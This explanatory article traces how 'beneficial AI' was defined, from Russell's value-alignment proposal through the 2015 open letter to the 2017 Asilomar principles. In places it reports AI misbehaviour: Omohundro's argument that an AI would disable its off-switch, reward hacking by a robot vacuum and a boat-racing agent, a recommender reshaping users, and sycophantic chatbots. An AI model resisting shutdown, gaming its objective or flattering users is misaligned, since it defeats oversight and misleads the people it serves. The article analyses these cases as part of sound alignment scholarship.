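# What societies should want from AI: how beneficial goals were defined, put to the public and explained

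## What does "beneficial AI" mean?

Beneficial AI is artificial intelligence whose development and use are good for people. AI researchers adopted the phrase around 2014 and 2015 to name a goal for their field, and companies, charities and governments have used it since. They disagree about whose good counts and who judges it. For example, a system can please the person using it but harm that person's family, or leave most people better off while breaking a rule that nearly everyone accepts.

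Artificial intelligence (AI) loosely means machines that do things that people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, planning a route or writing an essay. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for its chapter on AI are more exact, describing a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A chess program has one such objective. General-purpose AI is much broader. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines it as systems that can quickly learn to perform at a high level in any setting where people perform well.

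Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Russell does not expect machines to overtake people at a single moment, because different abilities may develop at different times. For example, a search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but has no memory. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what some person, group or standard requires.

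### From intelligence to benefit

For most of its history, AI research did not include benefit in its goal. In what Russell calls the standard model, people specify an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. A route planner looks for the path that minimises a measure such as distance or time. A reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error, looks for the behaviour that earns the most numerical reward. Researchers judge the machine's intelligence by how well it achieves the objective, and they leave the choice of objective to others.

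Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment published that November on the discussion site Edge.org, that the field should change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. In slides from 2020 hosted by TU Wien, he defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to further its own objectives, and as beneficial to the extent that they are likely to further ours.

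The change was needed because people are bad at writing objectives down. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the research agenda behind an open letter of the same year, gives the example of an owner who wants a clean floor and tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

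A vacuum cleaner with the wrong objective does little harm. The slides at TU Wien apply the same reasoning to social media, where the objective was to maximise clicks. The system can score well by learning what people want, as a designer might expect, but also by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. A more capable system does more of this. The most extreme case is superintelligence. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell takes up Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any objective gives a capable machine a reason to keep running, because a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. Such a machine would act to disable its off-switch. This argument, which assumes only a wrong objective and a very competent machine, not malice or consciousness, is the main one Russell uses to connect AI to existential risk.

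Russell's remedy is a machine whose only purpose is to realise human values. It starts out uncertain what those values are and learns about them from the choices people make. Russell and his colleagues expressed this mathematically as a game in which a human and a machine receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is.

A robot that is unsure whether a plan is good for its owner has a reason to let the owner switch it off. Suppose the robot estimates that the plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the owner will let a good plan run and press the switch on a bad one, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. So the robot does best by waiting and not disabling the switch. This result depends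 on the owner being able to tell good plans from bad ones and on the robot being really unsure, because a robot certain of +10 gains nothing by waiting.

Russell acknowledged difficulties with aligning AI to human values in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). He called "provably aligned" a deliberately provocative phrase, since "provably" and "human values" seem incompatible. Asked about people whose values differ, he suggested that machines could err on the side of doing nothing where values conflict, but said this might be difficult. Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to what people want. If a machine assumed that a chess player was perfectly rational, it would conclude from a losing move that the player wanted to lose. Preferences also change over a lifetime, and a machine might nudge them in directions that are easier to satisfy.

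A more basic objection is that preferences are the wrong target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about what matters to a person.

The 2015 research agenda says more simply that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Both "want" and "we" need explaining. Russell and colleagues acknowledge in the same document that nobody has formally defined "beneficial", so no proof about a system's behaviour can establish that the behaviour is beneficial.

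### What a person can want from a machine

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI laboratory DeepMind, distinguished different senses of "want" by listing six things with which designers could align a system. He mostly considered the case of one person and one machine.

| Target | What the system does | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
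| Instructions | What I tell it to do | It takes me literally. A program that learned to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles and never finished the race |
| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may be misinformed, or mean to do harm |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour suggests I prefer | Addiction and spite shape behaviour, and people who have had little learn to ask for little |
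| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to hurt someone |
| Interests | What is objectively best for me | Stealing may be in my interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it | People disagree about values, and about who may choose them |

Gabriel favors values, in the form of principles that combine several rows of the table. One such principle could let users direct the system freely as long as nobody else gets hurt. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), commercial developers rely heavily on preferences, which are further up the table, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want. However, a consensus is emerging that preferences alone are not enough.

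*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's last row is hard to use because he defines values too vaguely. It proposes defining them more narrowly, as the criteria a person uses to make a choice, excluding those that are only a means to something else. Researchers can ask people about these criteria, but the definition doesn't settle whose criteria should take priority when people disagree.

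### Three readings of "beneficial"

The definition also depends on who "we" are. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to focus on a single human operator. On that reading, a beneficial system does what its user wants, in whichever sense of "want" the designer has chosen.

A wider reading of "beneficial" includes everyone the system affects. *Aligned with Whom?*, by Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit (2022), calls the narrow reading direct alignment and the wide one social alignment, and illustrates each with a story. Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the data to avoid racial bias. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and discriminates anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the program didn't do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social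 network. It works, but political polarisation rises sharply, and he changes nothing. Social alignment has failed here, even though the system did what Mark wanted. Economists call the polarisation an externality, meaning a harm to people who had no part in the decision.

Counting everyone requires a rule for combining their welfare, and reasonable rules can rank the same outcomes differently. Simple addition ranks giving one person 10 units of welfare and another person 1 above giving each of them 5, while a rule that puts the worse-off person first ranks the equal split higher. Korinek and Balwit accept that the ideal can't be achieved in practice and settle for a partial ranking, in which society can order some outcomes but not others.

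On the remaining reading, a system is beneficial if it meets ethical standards that people widely share. Gabriel favors this reading because he thinks searching for the one true morality would end with some people imposing it on others. He hopes for principles that people can accept for different reasons, as a religious believer and a secular lawyer can both accept a ban on torture. Human rights are his leading candidate. He also borrows the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what their social position or beliefs will be.

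It is uncertain how much people agree on what makes AI beneficial. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 AI ethics documents that converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially over what those words mean. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in writing them. Human rights have a stronger claim to wide support, but they were written mainly to govern how states treat individuals and give a chatbot designer little guidance.

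### A companion chatbot, read three ways

Companion chatbots play the role of a friend, partner or confidant. A woman might talk to one every evening, like it very much, and over a year see less and less of her friends.

Evidence that chatbots cause this kind of withdrawal is mixed. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about twelve months later. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. The links were weak; the standardised coefficient between intensity of use and time with people was −0.17, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. The researchers measured time with people only at the second survey, so isolated people turning to chatbots would produce the same pattern.

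Experiments avoid that problem, but they are short. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week trial with 981 people, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that those who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. But the participants chose how long to talk, and the trial had no group without a chatbot. The null result and the worrying correlations could both be right, because ten minutes a day for three weeks is far less use than a nightly habit that lasts a year.

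If the woman's chatbot does draw her away from her friends, whether it is beneficial can depend on how we define benefit, even if we consider only her. It looks beneficial at first, because it follows her instructions and her nightly return reveals a preference for it. Whether it serves her informed preferences depends on what she would say if someone had shown her the whole year in advance. Some people would be horrified, and some would sign up anyway. If the test is her interests, the chatbot probably fails, because social relationships are on nearly every list of what makes a life go well, including Gabriel's.

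*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) suggests that users' approval of an AI cannot settle whether it is beneficial. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those whose chatbot took their side ended up 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiment recorded people's intentions after a single conversation and did not check whether they later apologised. Still, a company that trains its chatbot on user ratings would be training it towards flattery.

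The reading that counts everyone includes the friends, who have lost her company and her help without agreeing to it. Zhang and colleagues make this point about families and partners as well, and one participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said that talking to her AI companion had left her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. But a woman who takes up the cello or moves to Lisbon also has less time for her friends, and few people would call that harmful. Anyone who holds this reading needs to say which losses wrong the friends and which are a normal result of other people's freedom.

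Shared standards focus on how the chatbot behaved rather than how the year turned out. Most people would agree that it should not pretend to be human or use guilt to keep her from logging off. A chatbot that followed such rules might pass even if she ended up alone, but breaking them would mean failing even if her friendships survived. The case is harder when an honest, courteous chatbot can tell she is withdrawing. Respect for her autonomy and concern for her welfare are both widely shared standards, but the first suggests leaving her alone and the second suggests telling her to ring a friend. People behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, who don't know whether they would be the user or the friend, might well choose the nudge over silence or a ban, though that is a guess.

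### Users and citizens, systems and societies

The same woman might vote for a law that limits companion chatbots without contradicting herself, just as a driver can want to go fast and also want a speed limit. As a user, she decides what she would like this evening, taking everyone else's behaviour as given, while as a citizen she decides what rules should hold for everybody, including teenagers and the friends of other users.

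The usual way of training chatbots captures mostly the user's side of this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers, and developers use many such choices to steer the model. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that this kind of choice doesn't let people separate a personal preference from their view of the public good, and doesn't record their reasons. Surveys can ask about the public good directly, but the answers depend on how the question is asked.

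People also confuse goals for a system with goals for a society. "Tell the truth" and "allow people to switch you off" are goals for a system, and engineers can test whether a single machine meets them. Low unemployment and regular contact between friends are goals for a society. Every companion chatbot on the market could be polite and honest, and people across the country could still end up talking to machines instead of their friends. Korinek and Balwit conclude that social alignment needs governance from outside the system, through laws, social norms, markets and the design of the technology itself.

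Russell imagines general-purpose AI raising everyone on Earth to a living standard that would be respectable in a rich country, which he estimates would increase world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. He also describes two problems that engineers could not prevent by building a perfectly obedient system. Companies, elites or countries might hoard the technology and its benefits, and people might slowly lose the ability to run civilisation as they hand that work to machines that do only what they ask.

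### The organisations that use the word

Max Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, in 2014. It organised the conferences that produced the 2015 open letter and the 2017 Asilomar Principles, and has since campaigned for limits on AI. Russell's conference slides (Future of Life Institute, 2017) list FLI and OpenAI beside his aim of turning AI research towards provably beneficial systems. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, does research and advocacy on catastrophic risks from AI, including extinction. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It makes the Claude models and says its purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity.

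OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits "all of humanity". This is a goal for society, so pleasing the user is not enough to meet it, but it leaves the standard of benefit open. "All" could mean that humanity gains in total, that each person gains something, or that nobody ends up worse off. A technology that enriched most people while others lost their livelihoods would meet the first standard but could fail the other two. Gabriel describes an even stricter standard that people might choose behind the veil of ignorance, under which AI would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned.

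## How did the conferences of 2015 and 2017 set goals for AI?

The Future of Life Institute held two private conferences at which researchers tried to agree on what AI should be for. After the first, in Puerto Rico in January 2015, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for research on beneficial AI. Guests at the second conference, held at Asilomar in California in January 2017, approved 23 short principles. Neither group defined "beneficial", and both chose wording that people with different definitions could sign. This helped the documents gain support but left them hard to apply.

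### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Puerto Rico conference ran from 2 to 5 January under the title "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". All three founders of DeepMind sat on the committee that planned it, along with Russell, Tegmark and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), helped pay for it. The group photo caption in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists 79 people, including AI researchers, economists, philosophers, Google's chief lawyer and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX.

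After some overview talks, the guests spent half a day on each of four subjects: AI's effect on the economy, how and when researchers might create human-level AI, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, and law and ethics. An intelligence explosion is a rapid and sustained process in which AI systems improve themselves.

FLI barred journalists and didn't let guests share what anyone had said without that person's permission. It wanted people to speak candidly, and some had reason to be guarded. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), written by a blogger who attended the later conference, describes a talk about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety. The speaker mentioned a young researcher who had studied the subject in secret so that his professor wouldn't find out, and who later learned that the professor was doing the same. But outsiders can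 judge a closed meeting only by what the guests chose to publish.

They published the open letter with a longer research agenda attached. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote the first drafts. They argued that AI researchers had mostly worked on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose", and that it was time to study how to make those techniques good for society as well as more capable. The signatories recommended more of that research, in economics, law and philosophy as well as computer science, but didn't ask for a law, a limit or a delay.

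Few people in the field had a reason not to sign the open letter. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, signed it. So did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was far more worried than LeCun about superintelligence. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* put the number of first signatories at over 70, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* reported over 4,000 by 18 January. The counter on the page where Russell and colleagues published the letter later reached 11,251, although the text beside it still gives "over 8,000". The first signatories were specialists, but members of the public could sign later, so the total is a poor guide to how many AI researchers agreed.

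On 15 January Musk announced that he would give 10 million dollars for research of the kind the letter recommended. FLI ran an open competition for the grants. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, FLI planned to give most of them to AI researchers and the rest to people working on economics, law, ethics and policy. One grant, for example, paid for *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines*, the ethicist Wendell Wallach's project at The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute.

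### What the research agenda covered

Russell and colleagues sorted their questions into short-term and long-term priorities. The first short-term questions are about economics, such as which jobs machines will take over and in what order, and whether GDP per person will still be a good measure of how people are doing. The next are about law. For example, if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year, carmakers might still face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths. The rest are about computer science, which the agenda splits into four areas. The long-term priorities cover the same four areas for much more capable systems.

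| Area | Short-term problem | Long-term problem |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: did I build the system right? | Proving that a self-driving car obeys its safety rules, when its designers know only part of the world it will drive in | Proving anything about a system that rewrites itself, perhaps many times |
| Validity: did I build the right system? | Writing requirements that rule out unwanted behaviour | Teaching a system values that are too complicated to write down |
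| Security | Keeping hackers from manipulating the system | Containing a system that may itself be the attacker |
| Control: if I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Handing control of a car back to the driver safely | Designing a system that will not stop people from switching it off or changing it |

"Long-term" refers to ability more than to dates. These priorities apply if researchers succeed in building systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues didn't claim that this was likely, but compared the research to home insurance, which people buy although their house will probably never burn down. To warn against confident dismissals, they recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. They also quoted a 2008–09 panel of AI researchers who were mostly sceptical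 of an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research on it.

The long-term priorities do not include economics or law. Russell and colleagues treated very powerful AI mainly as an engineering problem and did not address who would own it or gain from it.

They summed up the goal as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". In the agenda, this phrase explains the word "robust", and it suits the computer science because each row of the table describes a way for a machine to do something its makers did not want. Even there, validity causes trouble. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". Suppose engineers prove that a car will never hit another car (ψ) as long as other drivers stop at red lights (φ). The proof can be correct and the car can still fail to do what they want. Another driver may run a red light, which makes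 φ false, or the car may satisfy ψ by never leaving the garage.

The phrase suits the rest of the agenda much less well, because a system can do what its owner wants and still harm other people, as in Korinek and Balwit's story of Mark. Russell and colleagues asked whether oppressors and terrorists would come to favour autonomous weapons, but a dictator's weapon that kills the people he wants dead is working as he intended. The phrase also treats people as a single "we" who want the same thing, although the economic and legal questions are about people who want different things. A reader at Facebook and a reader who feared extinction could both include themselves in that "we", which probably made the letter easier to sign.

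### Who came to Asilomar

Some guests at the next conference raised this problem. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), the philosopher Patrick Lin recalled the inventor Ray Kurzweil saying on stage that even with a perfect AI, people would still face the social and political problem of guarding against its abuse.

The Asilomar event began on 3 January 2017 with a workshop where FLI's grant holders presented work on topics such as how machines could learn human values. The main conference ran from the evening of 5 January to 8 January. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) called it a "private gathering" and recalled that geneticists had met in the same town in 1975 to discuss the dangers of their own work.

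Sources differ on how many people attended. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director was there, gives 150. Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), on FLI's site, lists 156 people by name, plus one person in the photograph whom FLI could not identify. It omits at least two people on the programme, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the computer scientist Rao Kambhampati, so the total was probably close to 160. That is about twice as many as in the Puerto Rico photograph.

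The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) has biographies of a United Nations adviser, a drone-law specialist and the founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The guests also included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the head of the American Civil Liberties Union. Several guests now run rival AI companies, including Musk, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, who was then a researcher at OpenAI and now leads Anthropic. Most came from America or Europe. The blogger at Slate Star Codex wrote that the guests realised they lacked good contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers, whom they would need if they wanted to defuse an arms race.

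### How the guests chose the principles

Well before the 2017 Asilomar conference, the Future of Life Institute's staff read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of views on how people should manage it (*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar*, 2017). They shortened the list by looking for where the views overlapped. Then they surveyed the people they had invited, who suggested changes and additional principles, and they revised the list heavily in response.

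At Asilomar the guests split into small groups to discuss the draft. They improved some principles, added several new ones and sometimes wrote rival versions of the same one. FLI then asked all the guests whether they supported each version of each principle. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90 per cent of the guests.

The discussions varied from table to table. The Slate Star Codex blogger, who thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes", had a calm lunch with a Harvard professor who explained the moral ideas behind each principle. Friends at other tables told him that people rolled their eyes or became deeply invested, and his girlfriend said that some tables nearly came to blows.

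Under a 90 per cent threshold, about 17 people could keep a principle off the list if all of the roughly 160 guests voted. The safest way to avoid objections is to be vague about who must act, how much they must do and what should give way when two goals conflict. The final list is often vague in these ways. AI systems should be verifiably safe "where applicable and feasible". Planning for risks must be "commensurate with their expected impact". The prosperity that AI creates "should be shared broadly", but no person or institution is made responsible for sharing it.

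The threshold also measures how many people support a proposal, not how strongly they feel. A plan that 80 per cent of the room cares about passionately would fail, while a sentence that 95 per cent find acceptable would pass. Many of the economists were enthusiastic about teaching unemployed truck drivers to write software, according to Slate Star Codex, and Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, saw a need for guaranteed healthcare, education and basic income. None of this is in the principles. Human Rights Watch had made the case against autonomous weapons in a 2012 report, and Stephen Goose of that organisation spoke at Asilomar, but the guests agreed only that an arms race in such weapons "should be avoided". The vote may have removed stronger versions, or nobody may have proposed them, but FLI's account does not include the versions that fell short.

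At least 90 per cent of the guests supported each principle, but the share who supported the whole list could have been much smaller. If each principle had exactly 90 per cent support and the objections fell at random, only about 9 per cent of the guests (0.9²³) would have supported all 23. The real share was probably higher, because some principles must have had more than 90 per cent support and the same people tend to object repeatedly. Still, a person could honestly sign the list while disliking several of its principles.

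### The 23 principles

The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three groups.

- Research issues (1–5). Researchers should aim for beneficial intelligence, and investors in AI should also fund work on its beneficial use. Researchers should talk to policy-makers, trust and cooperate with each other, and not cut corners on safety in order to win a race.
- Ethics and values (6–18). AI systems should be safe, people should be able to find out why a system caused harm, and a system that takes part in a court decision should give an explanation that a competent person can check. Designers share moral responsibility for how people use their systems. The goals of highly autonomous systems should align with human values, and all systems should be compatible with dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. People should control their own data, and the use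 of that data must not unreasonably limit their liberty. AI should benefit as many people as possible, and its economic gains should reach everyone. Humans should choose which decisions to delegate. Whoever controls very advanced AI should respect and improve civic life, and everyone should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.
- Longer-term issues (19–23). People should not assume firm limits on what AI will be able to do, and they should plan for advanced AI as a possibly profound change in the history of life. They must prepare for catastrophic and existential risks. Strict controls must apply to systems that improve or copy themselves. Superintelligence should serve shared ethical ideals and all of humanity.

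Unlike the long-term part of the 2015 agenda, the longer-term group includes a political goal as well as technical ones. It also has some of the firmest language. Almost every principle uses "should", and only three use "must". Two of those three are in this group, one about catastrophic risks and the other about self-improving systems. The third is about liberty and personal data.

### Six principles up close

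The first principle, on the research goal, is that researchers should create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". It resembles the change of goal Russell had proposed in 2014. Lin signed the principles and generally agreed with this one, but pointed out in his interview with Conn that "beneficial" means different things to different people and that it is rare to benefit everybody. If researchers accept harming some people to help a larger number, they have adopted consequentialism, the view that only outcomes decide what is right. On that view, torturing a few people could be right if it made everyone else happier overall, but a person who believes in human rights would refuse to do it. Lin thought engineers slip into consequentialism easily because they like numbers. The principle doesn't commit anyone to consequentialism, but it gives no other way of deciding who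 may lose out.

The value alignment principle (10) applies to "highly autonomous" systems, whose designers should be able to assure people that the systems' goals and behaviour align with human values. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, told the Future of Life Institute that she would have made it more general, because a system that only advises a person also needs to share that person's values. For example, a program that recommends whether a judge should release a prisoner isn't highly autonomous, but the values built into it can still keep somebody in jail. A bigger difficulty is that principle 2, on research funding, lists what set of values AI should be aligned with as an open question. The guests therefore told designers to assure alignment with human values while acknowledging that nobody had settled which values those were. That is reasonable as a research programme, but a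 company could not use it as a test before releasing a product.

It is unclear how much redistribution the principle of shared prosperity (15) calls for. Suppose AI adds $100 billion to the income of a country with ten million adults. If the richest 1 per cent receive half of it, they gain $500,000 each, and everyone else gains about $5,050. Everybody is better off, but many people would say the money was not "shared broadly". The guests had different reasons for caring about this. Weld expected AI to put many people out of work and to widen income gaps, perhaps more than other recent technologies had. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued that a more equal society would be safer, since people are more likely to misuse AI in violent and unequal societies. If Bengio is right, people who care only about safety also have a reason to support redistribution.

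Under the human control principle (16), humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, told the Future of Life Institute that "it's not clear what it would mean to violate that rule". People build every AI system, so in some sense they have delegated every decision it makes. The principle also doesn't specify which humans should choose. When a bank lets a program decide on loans, people at the bank have chosen to delegate, but the applicant has had no say. Lin thought the right amount of control depends on the decision, and he used driving to show why control matters. Nobody blames a driver who swerves by reflex and hits another car, but if a self-driving car makes the same swerve, the harm can look premeditated because its makers settled the response in advance.

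Some experts expected human-level AI within a couple of decades, and others thought nobody would ever build it. The guests could not resolve this disagreement, so the capability caution principle (19) is only that, "there being no consensus", people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do.

The signatories quoted in Conn's *How Smart Can AI Get* (2017) accepted the Capability Caution Principle for different reasons. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, saw it as grounds for strict precautions. He compared it to cryptography, where experts plan for the worst case, and said the preparations would do no harm if AI turned out to be weaker than expected. Guruduth Banavar of IBM gave a reason that supports pressing ahead, because he worried that people might put artificial limits on how advanced AI could become.

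Weld had the most serious doubts. As a scientist he agreed with the principle, because he opposed unjustified assumptions about anything. But in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* he said the principle bothered him, because it seemed to imply that AI would become superhuman very soon and that people needed to worry about it now. He thought this distracted from nearer and possibly devastating problems, such as job losses or a terrorist programming an AI system to kill. He thought the immediate danger came more from how much power people gave a system than from how intelligent it was. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, could not hurt anyone, but Knight Capital's far less intelligent trading program lost $440 million in 45 minutes.

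Read strictly, the principle does not imply what Weld feared, because declining to assume a limit is different from assuming there is none. However, Conn's article explains the principle as the idea that it is safer to assume there are no upper limits. Weld's worry about how people would use the sentence was therefore fair, even if the sentence itself was harmless. The principle is also one-sided, since it warns against assuming that progress will stop, but the list has no matching warning against assuming that progress will be fast.

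Weld signed anyway. He told FLI that he had been "a little bit torn" because he disliked the wording of many principles and wanted the list to show which ones mattered most. But he thought its spirit was right. His case shows how people could agree on sentences under the 90 per cent rule without agreeing on priorities.

Under the common good principle (23), people should develop superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and for the benefit of everyone rather than a single state or organisation. It therefore requires both shared standards and a benefit to everyone, two meanings of "beneficial" that Gabriel later separated. Lin called it perhaps the most ambitious of the 23 and said the hard part would be working out what the shared ideals are, because everybody will claim that their own ethics are best. The word "only" makes it stricter than most of the list,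 since if taken seriously it would forbid anyone to build superintelligence for private gain. But it leaves the builders to judge whether they comply, so a single company could develop superintelligence in secret and think it had complied because it sincerely believed it was acting for humanity.

### What became of the principles

More than 1,500 people had signed the Asilomar principles by the end of January 2017, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), and FLI's counter later reached 5,720. In June 2023, California Assembly Member Hoover introduced a resolution for the state legislature to support the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and policy. The text in AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) cites the signatures of 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 "leaders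 in government, industry, and academia", which add up to FLI's total. FLI's own page calls the larger group "others" and invites any reader to sign.

It is unclear whether the California Legislature's resolution *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) passed. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024, but the legislative record shows it going to a committee in August 2023 and nothing after that. California's two-year legislative session also ended on 30 November 2024, so AGORA's date may only mark the day the resolution lapsed. Adoption would have changed little in law, because the only task the text assigns is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send out copies.

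Many other organisations were also writing principles. Jessica Fjeld, who led a study comparing them, said in the Berkman Klein Center's *Can AI Be Virtuous* (2020) that they had been "coming out hot and heavy" from companies, governments and advocacy groups, and that they converged on general themes. A 2019 survey of 84 documents by Anna Jobin and colleagues, which Gabriel cites, found similar convergence. The Asilomar list covers four of the five themes on which those documents converged. It has no principle on fairness in the sense of equal treatment, though the principle on dignity and rights comes close. The words "bias" and "discrimination" do not appear in the list, although a program that rejects job applicants because of their race was a realistic worry in 2017.

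The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says on its page *Asilomar AI Principles* that the principles are broadly recognised as "formative" for many later efforts. The similarity between the principles and later lists is weak evidence for that. Lin praised FLI for doing "something like a meta-analysis" of lists already published by others, including Stanford, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House. If later authors drew on the same material, their lists would resemble FLI's even if nobody had copied Asilomar.

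The format had successors. In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security, which led to *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). This time the conference secretariat adopted the principles, based on the experts' discussions.

### Can principles work without enforcement?

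The most common objection to the Asilomar Principles is that a developer can sign them and change nothing. No one checks whether signatories comply or penalizes those who don't. The principles are also worded too vaguely to make clear what would break them, so it is hard to accuse anyone of doing so.

Weld complained that the principle on autonomous weapons has no "operational form". Each country in an arms race can say that it is only making its own weapons more accurate and that the other should relax, and the principle gives no way to tell which of them is at fault. Lin had a similar problem with the word "commensurate" in the principle on catastrophic risks, because planners could call very different responses commensurate depending on how they weigh risks. A 0.000001 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth means 80 expected deaths, the same as an accident certain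 to kill 80. If planners go by expected deaths, the two deserve equal effort, but if they go by probability they can ignore the first, and if they go by the worst outcome they should spend almost everything on it.

In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers wrote that they hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". In the following months, FLI published a series of articles and interviews in which signatories criticised the wording. FLI did not present the principles as rules, which is a fair answer to the charge that the list failed as regulation. It is a weaker defence of the California resolution, because its supporters wanted the same principles to guide public policy.

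Some signatories thought unenforced norms could still influence people. Susan Schneider, a philosopher who attended, said in Conn's *Susan Schneider Interview* (2017) that it was important to set guidelines even though some organisations, including governments, might not follow principles of transparency and cooperation. Lin compared norms to Hollywood films, which change people's behaviour without any law. He thought principles were much better than nothing, but warned that people were "in for a rough ride" if principles were the "primary line of defense".

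The Slate Star Codex account suggests that the meeting may have mattered more than the text. Prominent researchers, including some who doubted that superintelligence was a real concern, heard other prominent people call for safety research and saw the room applaud. Each then knew that the others had heard it too, which made the subject safer to work on. The blogger added drily that this led them all to believe that everyone agreed, whether or not they did.

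None of these replies includes an example of a developer changing a decision because of the principles. That doesn't prove there were none, since companies seldom explain their decisions in public and a norm can influence decisions without anyone citing it. The grants are much easier to trace. Musk's money paid people to work on problems from the 2015 agenda, and two years later they presented the results at Asilomar.

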